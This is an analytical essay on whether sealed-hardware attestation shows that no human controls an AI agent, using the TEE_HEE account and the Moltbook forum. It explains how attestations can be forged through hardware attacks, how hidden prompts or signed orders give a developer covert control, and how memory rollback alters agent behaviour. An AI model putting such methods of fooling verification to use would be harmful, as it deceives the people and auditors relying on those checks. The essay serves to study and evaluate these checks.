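# What proving that no human controls an AI agent does and does not establish

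## The claim that no human controls an agent

An AI agent is a program that calls a language model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as publishing a post or making a payment, and then calls the model again with the result. Since 2024, some developers have run agents inside sealed hardware and said that this proves no human controls them. They offer the proof because, when a social network profile attributes its posts to an AI, a person may be writing them or choosing which of twenty drafts to publish, and readers can't tell from the profile.

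The makers of TEE_HEE, an agent that began posting on X in October 2024, call the difficulty of ruling out a human operator the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine that hid a human player. In an article about the project published by Nous Research, they give the example of Truth Terminal, an AI personality on X whose output a human copied and posted by hand. The human may have copied it faithfully, but nobody else could check, and the same person could post or delete anything on the account. The makers add that a promise not to interfere would not have helped, because people cannot forget a password on purpose.

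### The parts of an agent and who can reach them

An agent has six parts that matter here. The model generates text from the text it is given. The prompt is text that describes the agent's character and task and is sent to the model with every call. The memory is a set of files or a database from which the agent reloads its history, because the model keeps nothing between calls. The control loop is ordinary code that starts the agent, combines the prompt and memory, calls the model and acts on the reply. The tools are the connections through which the agent posts, browses or pays, and the credentials are the passwords, access tokens and private keys that the tools need.

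These parts seldom sit in one place. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, describes agents built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework. The editable files that hold such an agent's character and memory are on its user's hard drive or virtual machine, while the model is often a rented service, so that the physical computer producing the agent's words can change from one task to the next. Several parties can therefore act on the same agent:

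| Party | What it can ordinarily do |
|---|---|
| Developer: designs, configures and launches the agent | Write the code and prompt, pick the model, create the accounts |
| Operator: can instruct or change the agent after launch; often the developer | Send it instructions, edit its files, post from its accounts |
| Host: owns or runs the machine on which it executes | Read or alter the program's memory, copy its keys, switch it off |
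| Model provider: runs the language model | Change the model, or alter the text that comes back |
| Platform: runs the site where the agent is active | Suspend the account, choose what appears in its feed |
| Public | Write things that the agent will read |

Someone who runs OpenClaw on a laptop is developer, operator and host at once. The platform can have more power than its row suggests. Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, asks agents to install a small add-on. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found in *Form Without Function* that an agent with this add-on fetches an instruction file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follows it step by step. When Moltbook redesigned that file in early March, the number of posts per day fell by half without the agents' owners having to do anything.

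### Enclaves, measurements and attestations

The administrator of an ordinary server can read any program's memory and change the program while it runs. An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware shields from the machine's owner and administrators. Intel makes two kinds, SGX and TDX. TDX shields a whole virtual machine.

Shielding alone doesn't help a stranger, who can't see into the enclave either and so can't tell what is running there. So when the enclave starts, the system also computes a measurement, which is a hash, or short fingerprint, of the code and settings loaded into it. Changing one character of the code changes the fingerprint. The enclave can then produce an attestation, also called a quote, which is a statement signed under the hardware or cloud maker's key. It contains the measurement and a small piece of data supplied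 by the program itself, such as an account name.

A verifier is anyone who checks an attestation to decide whether to rely on the agent. The verifier confirms that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, computes the measurement of the published code, and compares it with the measurement in the attestation. If they match, and nobody has broken the hardware, that code started in a real enclave. The code could still hide something the measurement would not reveal, such as a secret command for its developer, so somebody has to read the source. The makers of TEE_HEE tell anyone who wants to be convinced to do so.

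### The TEE_HEE experiment

TEE_HEE went live on 29 October 2024. A team from Nous Research, an AI company, and Teleport/Flashbots, a group from the Ethereum cryptocurrency world, built it to own an X account and an Ethereum wallet that the team could not use. Securing the wallet was easy because the program generated the private key inside the enclave and never sent it out. The X account took more work because a person had opened it and knew the password. The team gave the program the login of an email account. A browser inside the enclave checked that this email account had no recovery option and changed its password to a new one generated for the purpose. It then logged in to X, changed that password too, linked the X account to the email address, and removed the phone number, connected apps and open sessions, any of which would have let a human back in. The agent then posted every 30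 minutes, with its memory database and control loop also inside the enclave. Immediately after the password change, the program requested its attestation and included the account's name, so that a stranger could connect the code in the enclave with that account.

The makers wrote that if an AI lacks such an attestation, "it's not an agent, it's just a sophisticated puppet". Phala, the company whose Dstack software ran the virtual machine, wrote that anyone could confirm the agent was following only its public code, without interference even from its creators. The makers were more careful in parts of their own article. They exempted the human work of setting the system up, and they acknowledged relying on OpenRouter, an outside service that passes requests on to language models, to run the model's queries faithfully. After seven days the program printed the account credentials to a log so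 that the administrator could recover the account or hand it to a new AI. The system also ran on one machine, which the team could unplug.

The most awkward of these admissions is that the agent relied on OpenRouter. The model that wrote each post ran outside the enclave. If OpenRouter, or a company behind it, had sent back different text, the sealed program would have posted it, and the attestation would have looked the same.

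According to Phala's timeline, somebody created a cryptocurrency token named after the technology 34 minutes after the announcement, and its nominal value reached $45 million. Phala denied any connection with the developers and argued that the attestation made it easy to verify that the agent and the token had no link. That claim is too strong, because an attestation lets a reader check whether the sealed code contains any routine for issuing or trading a token, but not who outside the enclave bought one.

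### Why watching the agent does not settle it

Moltbook raised the same doubt on a far larger scale, and without any sealed hardware. In its first days, agents there discussed their own consciousness, founded a crustacean-themed religion and published manifestos against humanity, and many commentators took this for unplanned machine behaviour. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to the platform's documentation, humans could not post and could only configure their agents and watch.

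The documentation was wrong about this. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes how a key left in the site's public code gave Wiz's researchers access to the whole database. The 1.5 million registered agents had about 17,000 human owners. A person could post under an agent's name with a basic web request, and the site could not tell an AI from "just a human with a script". Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders could write to the core systems as well as read them. The site did set a puzzle to keep humans from posting, but *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) points out that a person could solve it by hand or with a language model.

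With the front door open, researchers tried to tell from behaviour which agents were running by themselves. The best-known attempt is by Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, who collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over fourteen days. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a timer, its "heartbeat", which Li took to be four hours or more on Moltbook. An agent left alone should then post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts it on a whim makes the intervals uneven. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an agent's posts,

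CoV = s / m,

where m is the average gap and s the standard deviation of the gaps. Four gaps of 4 hours each give a CoV of 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average, but s is 6 and the CoV is 1.5. Li rated agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1.0 as human-influenced.

Only 9,838 agents had the five posts that the calculation required. Of these, 15.3% were rated autonomous, 54.8% human-influenced and the rest in between. The rated agents were fewer than a fifth of those in the study, and the 1,510 rated autonomous were 2.7% of the total. Li also traced six viral themes, including the religion and the manifestos, and found that none began with a clearly regular poster, although two of the six first posters had no usable rating.

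Li had no agents whose true status was known and so looked for an outside check. The shutdown that followed the security breach, which lasted about 44 hours, seemed to provide one. The site reset every agent's access token, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted were irregular, against 36.9% overall, and Li concludes that the human-operated agents came back first. The difference is large but hard to interpret. If every agent needed a human to reconnect it, the data can't distinguish an owner who only entered a new token from one who also dictated the next post. Li also contradicts this account elsewhere, explaining a burst of regular posting after the restart by saying that heartbeat-driven agents needed no reconnection and resumed before the humans did.

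The dates are also uncertain. The dates in Li's methods section imply a shutdown of about 68 hours, whereas *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) has a 41.7-hour gap in its own Moltbook timeline. Li, who finished the study in under three weeks, warns that errors may remain.

The shutdown may also have distorted the ratings themselves. An agent that posts thirty times, exactly four hours apart except for one 48-hour gap while the site was down, would have a CoV of about 1.5. That is well inside the human-influenced range, though no human influenced its timing. Li describes discarding gaps shorter than one second but mentions no correction for the shutdown. If there was none, regular agents that were active before and after the shutdown counted as human-influenced, and the 54.8% is too high by an unknown amount.

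Even with clean data, uneven timing would be poor evidence of a person, because an agent can wake on a regular schedule and find nothing worth posting. If it posts at random on a fraction p of its wakes, the CoV of its gaps is √(1 − p), so it has to post on more than three wakes in four to score below 0.5. An agent that posts on one wake in ten scores 0.95. Lewis lists more ordinary causes of irregularity: another user mentions the agent, a failed request is sent again, the laptop is off, or the owner has run out of paid model usage. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at the 100 most active agents still running at the end of their forty-day window and found that 99 were irregular. The busiest had performed 58,995 actions at a median interval of 0.012 seconds, too fast for a person typing. Their analysis included comments, whereas Li counted only posts to separate an agent's schedule from its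 reactions to other agents. The result therefore does not directly refute Li's figures, but it does show that automated accounts can be very irregular.

Different timing tests also flag different shares of the same agents. Luo and colleagues wanted to exclude human-run accounts from their sample of 10,659. A test that combined night-time activity, long silences, uneven hourly posting and weekend posting flagged 8.8% of them. Li's threshold of 1.0 flagged 20.1%.

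Regular or superhuman timing is better evidence, but of automation rather than of the absence of human control. Lewis holds that regularity can settle that an account is automated, and gives the case of eudaemon_0, an agent that once published two comments of more than 700 characters each less than a thousandth of a second apart. Nobody typed those comments as they appeared, but somebody could have written them earlier and left a script to post them, or told the model what to argue. Li concedes that an operator could schedule prompts to imitate a heartbeat. In Li's data, four accounts produced 32% of all comments in the early period, often within seconds of one another on the same post. Li attributes this precision to one person running a script, whereas Lewis takes comparable precision to rule out a human puppeteer. Both can be right about their cases, because the time at which text is posted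 does not establish where it came from.

### What "no human control" could mean

An attestation is evidence about the machinery behind the posts, which no amount of watching can supply. How much it proves depends on what the phrase "no human controls it" is supposed to cover. It could mean any of these:

- No human holds the agent's passwords or keys. This is confidentiality: named parties cannot read the agent's secrets.
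- The code, stored data and outputs are as they should be, and nobody has altered them without authority. This is integrity.
- Nothing that a given party does after launch makes any difference to what the agent does. This is non-interference, and a team that can unplug the machine does not meet it.
- No party has a privileged channel, meaning a way to affect the agent that the general public lacks. An agent that reads everyone's replies on equal terms could meet this condition, and its developer could still steer it by choosing what to write to it.
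- Nobody settled the agent's conduct before launch through its design, prompts or training, or by choosing which copy to launch. This would be freedom from prior influence. Luo and colleagues found that agents' posts resembled their owners' earlier posts on X even when the owner had given the agent no public description.

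## What an attestation says and what must be added to it

TEE_HEE's makers offer as proof an attestation, which is a short technical document. Nous Research lists its four most important fields: a hash called MRTD, data supplied by the program, the hardware configuration, and a chain of signatures. None of them records who owns the machine, who else might know the password, or who can change the text returned by the language model. A verifier has to get that information elsewhere.

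### The four fields

The makers describe MRTD as the hash of the whole virtual machine image and its settings. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025), which examined a later version of the framework that TEE_HEE ran on, reports that MRTD covers only the early firmware that starts the machine. Four further values, RTMR0 to RTMR3, cover the rest of the start-up: the firmware stage, the core of the operating system, its start-up options (which include a hash of the main file system), and the application. A verifier who compared only MRTD would confirm the firmware and learn nothing about the agent. The quote contains all five values, so a full check is possible, but if the makers' version worked the same way, readers who relied on their description would check only the firmware.

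The second field, where TEE_HEE's program put its account name, holds 64 bytes. The hardware signs whatever the program puts there without checking whether it is true. Any other program in an enclave could put the same name in its own quote, although its measurement would differ. The name is evidence that the program controls the account only because the published code changes the password before requesting the quote.

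The hardware configuration indicates whether the machine's firmware was known to be secure when the quote was made. A careful verifier follows the signature chain up to Intel and checks whether Intel has since revoked any certificate in it. zkSecurity found that the framework's verification library did not check for revoked certificates, although Intel's public list already included some revoked because of compromised keys. The developers have since added the check.

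### What a verifier learns from r = f(x, s)

In the general form of such a proof, a public program f runs inside an enclave on a public input x and a secret input s, and produces a result r = f(x, s). The enclave records m, the measurement of f. The program then computes d = Hash(x, r) and places it in the data field, so the signed document contains both m and d. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to show that an agent's replies passed through a published safety filter.

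If m matches the published code, the verifier knows that f is exactly the program that ran. The verifier also knows that x and r are the real input and output, because the published code puts them into d. The verifier learns nothing about s except that f accepted it and handled it as the code prescribes. In the system built by Jin and colleagues, s is the developer's entire agent, including its prompt, so a proof of this form can be valid even if s is a list of orders.

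In TEE_HEE's case, f is the published code, and s includes the login details the team typed in and the new passwords the program generated. The quote commits only to the account name, not to any posts or to the text the model returned. A reader can only infer that a particular post came from the enclave, on the grounds that nothing else can log in to the account. If anyone else has a working login, that inference fails for every post.

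Nous Research mentions a more direct method. The agent signs each message with its private key, and readers disregard any message without a signature. Someone who obtained the X password could still post under the agent's name but could not produce its signature.

### From "this code ran here" to "no human controls this agent"

At best, the document establishes that certain code started in a genuine enclave. A verifier who wants to conclude that no human controls the agent needs seven premises:

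| Premise | Evidence for it | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware is genuine and unbroken | Signature chain, list of withdrawn certificates, assurance about who has had physical access | Chip maker, data centre |
| The measurement matches published code | A fresh build from the source that gives the same hash | Anyone, if the build is repeatable |
| That code has no command path | A reading of the whole source | Independent auditors |
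| The credentials have no other holder | The takeover code, plus the account records of the platform and email provider | Auditors, the platform, the email provider |
| Nothing loaded later gives control | A list of everything fetched after the measurement, each item fixed by its hash | Developer, with an auditor to check it |
| Outside services are not levers | Attestations from those services, or a reason to trust them | Model provider and any go-between |
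| The statement still holds now | A new quote made in answer to the verifier's own challenge | The running enclave |

The match with published code is the easiest of these to check, because an outsider can do it without anyone's cooperation. It requires a build that gives the same result every time, which not every supplier offers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written by an author at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that Google publishes and signs the firmware for its confidential virtual machines but does not release the source, so a customer can confirm that the firmware is Google's but cannot readily find out what it does.

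Command paths are harder to rule out. TEE_HEE's makers wrote that their virtual machine had no remote login and that an administrator could influence it only by stopping it. When zkSecurity audited the later version, its consultants found a helper program through which a host could run commands inside the machine, along with leftover login tools, neither of which belonged in the production image. As the system was then configured, the host could not start the helper without changing the measurements, and the consultants knew of no direct way to start the login tools. They still called the barrier protecting the helper brittle, and the developers removed the helper and tightened the image. The audit shows that developers can sincerely believe no command path exists while shipping most of one, but it is not evidence that anyone got into TEE_HEE, which ran on earlier code.

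The same audit found gaps in what the measurement covered. The system measured a configuration file but not the application itself, which the file could refer to by a movable label such as "latest". Whoever controlled the store from which the machine downloaded its software could replace the program behind the label. After the next restart, the machine would run the new program and produce the same valid attestation. The developers agreed to state in their documentation that production use requires fixed hashes. A host could also replace certain encrypted settings, such as the key for an outside service, without knowing the old values. An agent's model calls could then go through an account that somebody else manages.

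Jin and colleagues recommend that anything a developer adds after the measurement be plain text that cannot execute, so that it can't take over the sealed program. That protects the program, but text added to a prompt can still direct what the agent does.

Part of the evidence about the credentials does not exist. The published code shows that the program removes every recovery route its makers thought of. Only X and the email provider know whether another route remained on their side, and neither has made a statement that a verifier could check. The makers look forward to platforms running part of their login systems in their own enclaves, which would supply this evidence.

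Outside services present a similar problem. A sealed program can restrict its connections to the genuine server of a named service. Jin and colleagues point out that the public code then shows which services the agent calls and how, but they leave the verifier to decide whether to trust those services. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) warn in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of enclaves for AI agents, that protecting one component does not automatically protect memory services, tools or the connections between them.

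The last premise is that the evidence is current and not replayed. Forough and colleagues call this freshness and list it as a security goal in its own right. In TEE_HEE, the program released the credentials after seven days, so a human could then hold the password, but the quote from launch day still passed every check. Somebody who had checked only the signature and the hash would have had to read the code to learn about the deadline. The usual remedy is a challenge, which *Property Attestation* (Poritz, Schunter and colleagues, 2004) describes for an earlier generation of security chips. The verifier sends a value and the machine includes it in the signed reply, which shows that the reply was made after the value was sent.

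### How doubt accumulates

Suppose a verifier is 95% sure of each of the seven premises and they are independent, so that the truth of one has no bearing on the others. The probability that all seven are true is

0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70.

If seven premises each look safe at 95% probability, the conclusion is still only about 70% likely. At 90% each, it is about 48% likely. A verifier who wants to be 95% sure of the conclusion must be about 99.3% sure of each premise.

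These figures measure how strongly the argument supports the conclusion. The conclusion can be true even if the argument fails, for instance if someone has a spare password but never uses it. The probability that nobody is controlling the agent may therefore be higher than 70%, but the attestation doesn't support the higher figure.

The seven premises are unlikely to be independent. If each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true can be anywhere from 65% to 95%, depending on how often their failures coincide. The low end applies if they never do, because the seven 5% chances of failure then add up to 35%. Real failures probably cluster, because a team that is careful about command paths is likely to be careful about later downloads too, and the same auditor may examine both. The chance that all seven are true is therefore probably above 70%, which is roughly what it would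 be if they were independent.

A verifier should be uneasy that much of this extra confidence rests on the developer's honesty and skill, because the makers offered the attestation so that nobody would have to rely on those. Clustering also means that one failure casts doubt on other premises. If a quote is forged, the verifier no longer has any reason to think that the published code is running, or to rely on any conclusion drawn from reading it.

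### Why "there is no path" is hard to support

One matching hash can establish that particular code ran, but the claim that no human can direct the agent covers every route into the system, including those nobody has thought of. A single counterexample refutes it. A search that finds no such route supports the claim only to the extent that the search would have found a route if one existed.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose a verifier starts with a 20% suspicion that the code contains a command path, and an audit would detect such a path 70% of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining suspicion is

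(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 0.07.

A second clean audit that is equally good and fails independently lowers the figure from 7% to about 2%. If the second auditor uses the same methods and misses the same things, the figure stays at 7%. An audit's result also applies only to the code it covers. zkSecurity assigned two consultants for just under three weeks to parts of two codebases, and recommended further audits of the key-management system and the library that checks quotes. A clean result for the parts they read would not have shown that those two components were sound.

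Sometimes a developer can replace the negative claim with a positive one about a barrier. *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) gives the example of a remote party requiring a program to use a restricted interface for all its input and output, one that does not allow arbitrary network connections. The verifier then has to establish that the component enforcing the restriction is running, and a hash can support that. The barrier stops only the traffic it governs, and a barrier around an agent that reads replies on X must let those replies through.

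### Attesting a binary and attesting a property

That proposal was part of a wider argument, two decades before TEE_HEE, about what attestation should certify. Haldar and colleagues objected that the existing method identifies the exact program on a remote machine, while the party checking it wants to know how that program will behave. Knowing that a machine runs a certain version of Outlook doesn't settle whether the program respects a security policy. The checking party has to take that on trust, usually from the vendor. Haldar and colleagues also called the method static because it happens once and doesn't show the program's later state or the input it is working on.

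Poritz and colleagues at IBM named the two approaches. Binary attestation reports which program files (binaries) a machine has loaded. Property attestation assures the verifier that the machine has a stated security property, whatever software provides it. In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, also from 2004, Sadeghi and Stüble favored property attestation partly because they feared that companies would accept only the hashes of mainstream systems and so shut out Linux. They also noted that a harmless update changes the hash even when the properties stay the same.

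"No human controls this agent" is a property, but TEE_HEE's quote is a binary attestation, so someone has to determine whether the attested software has that property. Sadeghi and Stüble would have a trusted third party evaluate a configuration and certify that it has the property. TEE_HEE's makers left the evaluation to each reader. Few readers can audit source code, so an independent certifier would be an improvement, though it would also be one more party to trust. The proposal by Haldar and colleagues needs less human judgement because a trusted layer of software checks or enforces the property itself, but the verifier still has to identify that layer by its hash.

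Even a good certifier can certify only properties that somebody can determine. Sadeghi and Stüble concede that working out which properties a configuration enforces is difficult in practice and may be impossible. Some properties of AI models can be determined. A sealed program can compute and report a model's score on a fixed test, for example, and *Laminator* (2024) describes a system that produces attested "property cards" for machine-learning models. Nobody has a comparable test for the absence of control. An auditor might certify that the code contains no routine for accepting an operator's commands. But examining the code can't establish whether X's staff can enter the account or who can reach the machine, because those aren't facts about the code.

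The word "attestation" can hide this gap. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an entry in a security guide, describes enclaves and also defines attestation as technical assurance about properties such as a model's performance, fairness and robustness. A reader could easily mistake an enclave's quote for a guarantee of good conduct. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's enclave technology, states more exactly that attestation proves "what code was loaded, not that the code is correct".

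### What the hardware attacks mean for the claim

Everything so far has taken the hardware premise for granted. In 2025, researchers published several attacks on enclaves by people with physical access to the machine. TEE.fail, disclosed that October, is the most relevant to TEE_HEE because it works against Intel's TDX, which TEE_HEE used. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that a hobbyist could carry out the attack for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. They extracted signing keys from fully updated machines that Intel's checks rated as trustworthy. With such a key, they could sign attestations for programs that were not running in an enclave.

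A forger with such a key can fill in all four fields of a quote like TEE_HEE's. The signature traces back to Intel, the hardware appears up to date, the measurement matches the published code, and the data field can contain any account name. Chuang and colleagues tested the Dstack framework and found that every application relying on it loses the guarantees of TDX.

The chip makers do not intend to repair this in existing products. In its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that the technology is not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update cannot fix the fault in current processors. Almost a year later, Sakurai judged in *TEE Anchor* (2026)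 that it was unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

Companies that rely on enclaves answered that the attack requires physical access to the machine. Flashbots pointed out that the demonstration against its software used a test machine in a laboratory and did not reflect its production system. Phala (2025) told customers that they remained protected, but conceded that attestation alone doesn't prove where a program is running. The need for physical access is a reasonable answer for a bank that rents machines in a guarded data centre and worries about strangers. It is a much weaker answer when an agent's developer also hosts it, because the person with physical access is the one whose control the attestation is supposed to rule out. TEE_HEE's makers could unplug its machine, so they, or somebody acting for them, could probably reach it. The attack became public a year after the agent's launch,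 and there is no sign that anyone used it on TEE_HEE. But anyone shown a similar quote today from a machine the developer holds can't rule out that the attack was used.

Keeping people away from the machine may not be enough either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which one generation of AMD server chips derives its attestation keys. This result doesn't directly affect TEE_HEE, which ran on Intel hardware, but it does mean that restricting physical access isn't enough to establish the hardware premise for every enclave.

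The response has been to add evidence of custody, meaning who physically holds the machine. In Sakurai's proposed scheme, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it manages, and the verifier checks that identifier against the one in the attestation. The check took about five milliseconds in tests on Intel hardware. Intel has proposed a similar mechanism for its own chips. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, attestations from Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds already carried the operator's endorsement, while those from Google's ordinary confidential machines did not, though work to add it was reportedly under way. According to the same essay, every enclave network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could run a machine or began to do so.

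Custody evidence shifts trust to the company that runs the data centre. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the endorsing organisation's own machines. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes the result in commercial clouds, where the customer trusts a company to guard the hardware but distrusts it as the manager of the software layer.

In the earlier arithmetic, if a verifier lowers the hardware premise from 95% to 50% because nobody knows who holds the machine, their confidence in the conclusion falls to about 37%. An endorsement from an independent data centre could restore most of that lost confidence, but one from the developer's own organisation would not. Under Sakurai's scheme, any organisation can issue certificates for its own machines, so the verifier must check who signed the certificate.

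## Confidentiality and integrity

If an independent data centre guards the machine, the chip works as designed and the measurement matches the published code, the enclave gives the agent both confidentiality and integrity. TEE_HEE's makers based their case on these two properties. According to Nous Research, an agent's accounts need both, while its memory, control loop and model may be public as long as nobody can tamper with them. But an agent with both properties can still take orders from its developer.

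### What an enclave guarantees

Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves*, set out what a user can expect after sending a program to an enclave on somebody else's computer. They write ⟦e⟧ for the set of all runs that a program e can produce when a computer executes it correctly. The set contains a run for every possible sequence of inputs. A platform provides "secure remote execution" if every run of e on it belongs to ⟦e⟧, and if an attacker who controls the operating system can see only what a stated function, obs, exposes. At a minimum, obs exposes the program's outputs. The definition breaks down into three properties:

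- **Secure measurement:** two enclaves with the same measurement start in the same state and behave identically when they receive the same inputs.
- **Integrity:** the attacker can affect a run only by choosing its inputs. If two runs start in the same state and receive the same inputs, their states and outputs match at every step, whatever else the attacker does.
- **Confidentiality:** the attacker learns nothing beyond obs. Take two runs that look the same through obs but involve different secrets. If the attacker starts both with the same knowledge and takes the same actions, the attacker also finishes both with the same knowledge.

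Subramanyan and colleagues wrote machine-checked proofs that models of Intel's SGX and of Sanctum, a processor from MIT, have these three properties. For SGX they could prove only a weaker form of confidentiality, because the operating system can learn something from how an SGX program uses memory. The proofs address software attacks and do not cover TDX, the kind of enclave TEE_HEE used. *Cerberus* (2022) extends the approach to enclaves that share memory and keeps the same three properties.

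The definition deliberately allows an attacker to refuse to run the program, run it any number of times, or restore an old version of a file the program saved to disk. The attacker may also choose everything the program reads from outside the enclave.

### Why an earlier copy defeats secrecy

The confidentiality property assumes that the attacker starts both runs with the same knowledge. It therefore doesn't cover someone who copied a password before it went into the enclave, because a different password would have meant a different copy. Keeping a credential secret supports a claim of exclusive control only if nobody had a copy beforehand.

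A person can prove that they know a password by logging in, but no test can show that they don't know it or have no copy of it. A developer's promise to forget a password is therefore not evidence that they no longer have it, and the only remedy is to make any earlier copy useless.

Nobody could have had an earlier copy of TEE_HEE's wallet key unless they could predict the chip's random numbers. Changing the X account's password was not enough to secure it, because any app the owner had once connected holds an access token that lets it post without the password. The program therefore had to cancel any such token before obtaining its own. X issued the program's token, so X can presumably cancel it too.

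Some secrets have to come from outside the enclave. If a developer supplies the access key for a paid model service, the enclave can hide the key from the host, but the developer still has the key and owns the account.

The program also has to keep secrets from the model. Putting TEE_HEE's wallet key in a prompt, for example, would have disclosed it to an outside company. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) generalizes this separation with a design in which a separate program holds the signing keys in secure hardware. The model can request an action, but it never has a key and cannot choose which website a signature will be valid for. Saying that an AI holds its own keys is therefore imprecise, because they are held by ordinary code that the developer wrote or chose.

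### Secrets kept from the verifier

Enclaves can also keep a developer's secrets from the public. In their safety-filter system, Jin and colleagues keep the developer's agent secret because it may be commercially valuable. In their tests, verification caught a changed line in the filter's code in all 10 trials, a changed byte in the attestation in all 100, and a changed reply in all 100. They did not test a change to the secret agent, and the proof would not reveal one. A developer could relaunch a financial adviser agent with an added instruction to recommend the developer's own fund, and users would still receive valid proofs.

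The code itself can be secret as well. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, notes that a verifier who has only the hash of a closed program can confirm only that "something with this digest" is running. Imamura's solution uses two further enclaves, both running public code. One audits the secret source code and signs the result together with the source's hash. The other compiles the same source and signs a statement linking that hash to the measurement of the finished program. If the hashes match, the verifier learns that the running program came from source code with those audit results, without seeing the source.

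Imamura built the auditing part for Python scripts, using an existing security scanner. The design accepts any kind of file, so a developer could in principle submit a hidden prompt to an AI auditor that looks for instructions favouring the developer. That would answer part of the objection to hidden prompts. However, as Imamura acknowledges, a developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones. A verifier should therefore specify the required audit rather than accept any certificate the developer offers.

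### Unaltered code that follows orders

Here is a short agent that an enclave could run exactly as published:

```
1   DEV_KEY = "the developer's public key"
2   memory = load_memory()
3   every 30 minutes:
4       order = read_new_message()
5       if signed_by(order, DEV_KEY):
6           text = order.text
7       else:
8           text = model(PROMPT, memory)
9       post(text)
10      memory = save(memory, text)
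```

Every half hour, the program checks for a new message. If the developer has signed one, the program posts its text word for word. Otherwise, it prompts the model to write a post.

This agent would pass every test of integrity. Its measurement matches the published code, nobody has altered its memory, and each post is what the program was supposed to produce. It would also pass the test of confidentiality, because the developer doesn't have or need the account's password. In Subramanyan and colleagues' terms, a signed order is one more input, and a run in which the program posts it belongs to ⟦e⟧. Integrity makes the developer's control more dependable, since the host can't remove lines 5 and 6.

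The signature check gives the developer a privileged channel, because anyone can send messages but only the developer can sign them with the developer's key. Anyone who reads these ten lines will notice it. In a real system, the same power could come from an update routine that installs any new code with the developer's signature, which is a normal and often sensible feature. It could also come from a hidden prompt instructing the model to obey anyone who uses a certain phrase, which reading the code would not reveal.

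### Stored memory

An agent's memory changes with every post, so a hash taken at launch can't cover it. Encryption with an integrity check lets the program detect an edited file, but not a rollback attack, in which somebody replaces the file with an older, genuine version. Subramanyan and colleagues' definition rules out rollback of the enclave's working memory while the program runs, but not of files on disk.

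A host can change an agent's behavior by restarting it from an old copy of its disk, even if the code is unaltered and every stored file is authentic. Suppose an agent promises on Monday never to sell its holdings and records the promise. If the host restarts it on Thursday from Sunday's disk, the agent has no record of the promise and may sell.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) describes how a system called Omega detects missing memory entries. Each entry carries a number from a trusted counter that only goes up. If the counter has reached 120 and the newest entry on disk is number 90, the system can tell that entries are missing. This protects the record itself, but it doesn't detect a false statement that the agent read somewhere and saved accurately.

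### When a key leaks

Readers recognise an agent by its account or its signature, and both depend on a secret. If TEE_HEE's password had leaked on the third day, an impostor could have posted as the agent even though its code, memory and attestation were still valid. If every message must be signed, readers rely on the signing key staying secret instead. A leaked signing key also casts doubt on older messages, because anyone who has it can sign a new message and backdate it unless messages carry a trusted date.

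*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) observes that a failure of integrity can destroy confidentiality, since altered code can send the secrets out, while a leak need not affect the computation. That is true inside the enclave, but if a credential leaks, readers can no longer rely on the agent's public output. Similarly, if a key that signs attestations leaks, they can no longer rely on the attestations.

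Adding more machines helps one property and harms the other. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that if several operators run the same program, one honest operator is enough to expose a false result, while each additional operator who holds a secret is another person who could leak it. Suppose five operators each have an independent 5% chance of being corrupt. The chance that all five are corrupt, so that nobody reports a false result, is

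0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003,

or about one in three million. The chance that none of them leaks the secret is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

The validating machines in Secret, a blockchain network, all share one master key. Chuang and colleagues found that they could obtain this key by attacking a single machine.

An agent like TEE_HEE would gain little from replication. A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, so honest operators would get different results. Every machine able to post would also need access to the account.

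Governments might also be able to obtain a secret. According to the same essay, a US national security letter can require a cloud company to hand over records without telling the customer, and the government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023. The essay also speculates that chip makers keep the root keys of their processors. If they do, a government that could compel both the chip maker and the cloud company could defeat the enclave. There is no sign that this has happened to any agent, but the possibility is a reason to read "no human can get the password" as a claim about particular people only.

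### VET's definition of an authentic output

A better way to deal with impostors is to attach a proof to each output, so that readers needn't rely on who holds the account. Verifiable Execution Traces (VET) is a formal framework for doing this. Grigor and colleagues designed it for agents whose host may swap the model, invent messages or impersonate the agent. They cite posts on X that accuse developers of impersonating their own agents for profit and of manipulating outputs to advertise tokens.

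VET treats an agent A as a core, which is the language model, plus a set of tools. At each step the core receives the transcript so far and returns some text and perhaps some requests to tools. The tools' answers then join the transcript. The full record of these steps is an execution trace, τ. A message m is authentic if it belongs to the set

L_A = { m : some valid trace τ of A contains m as text or as an input to a tool }.

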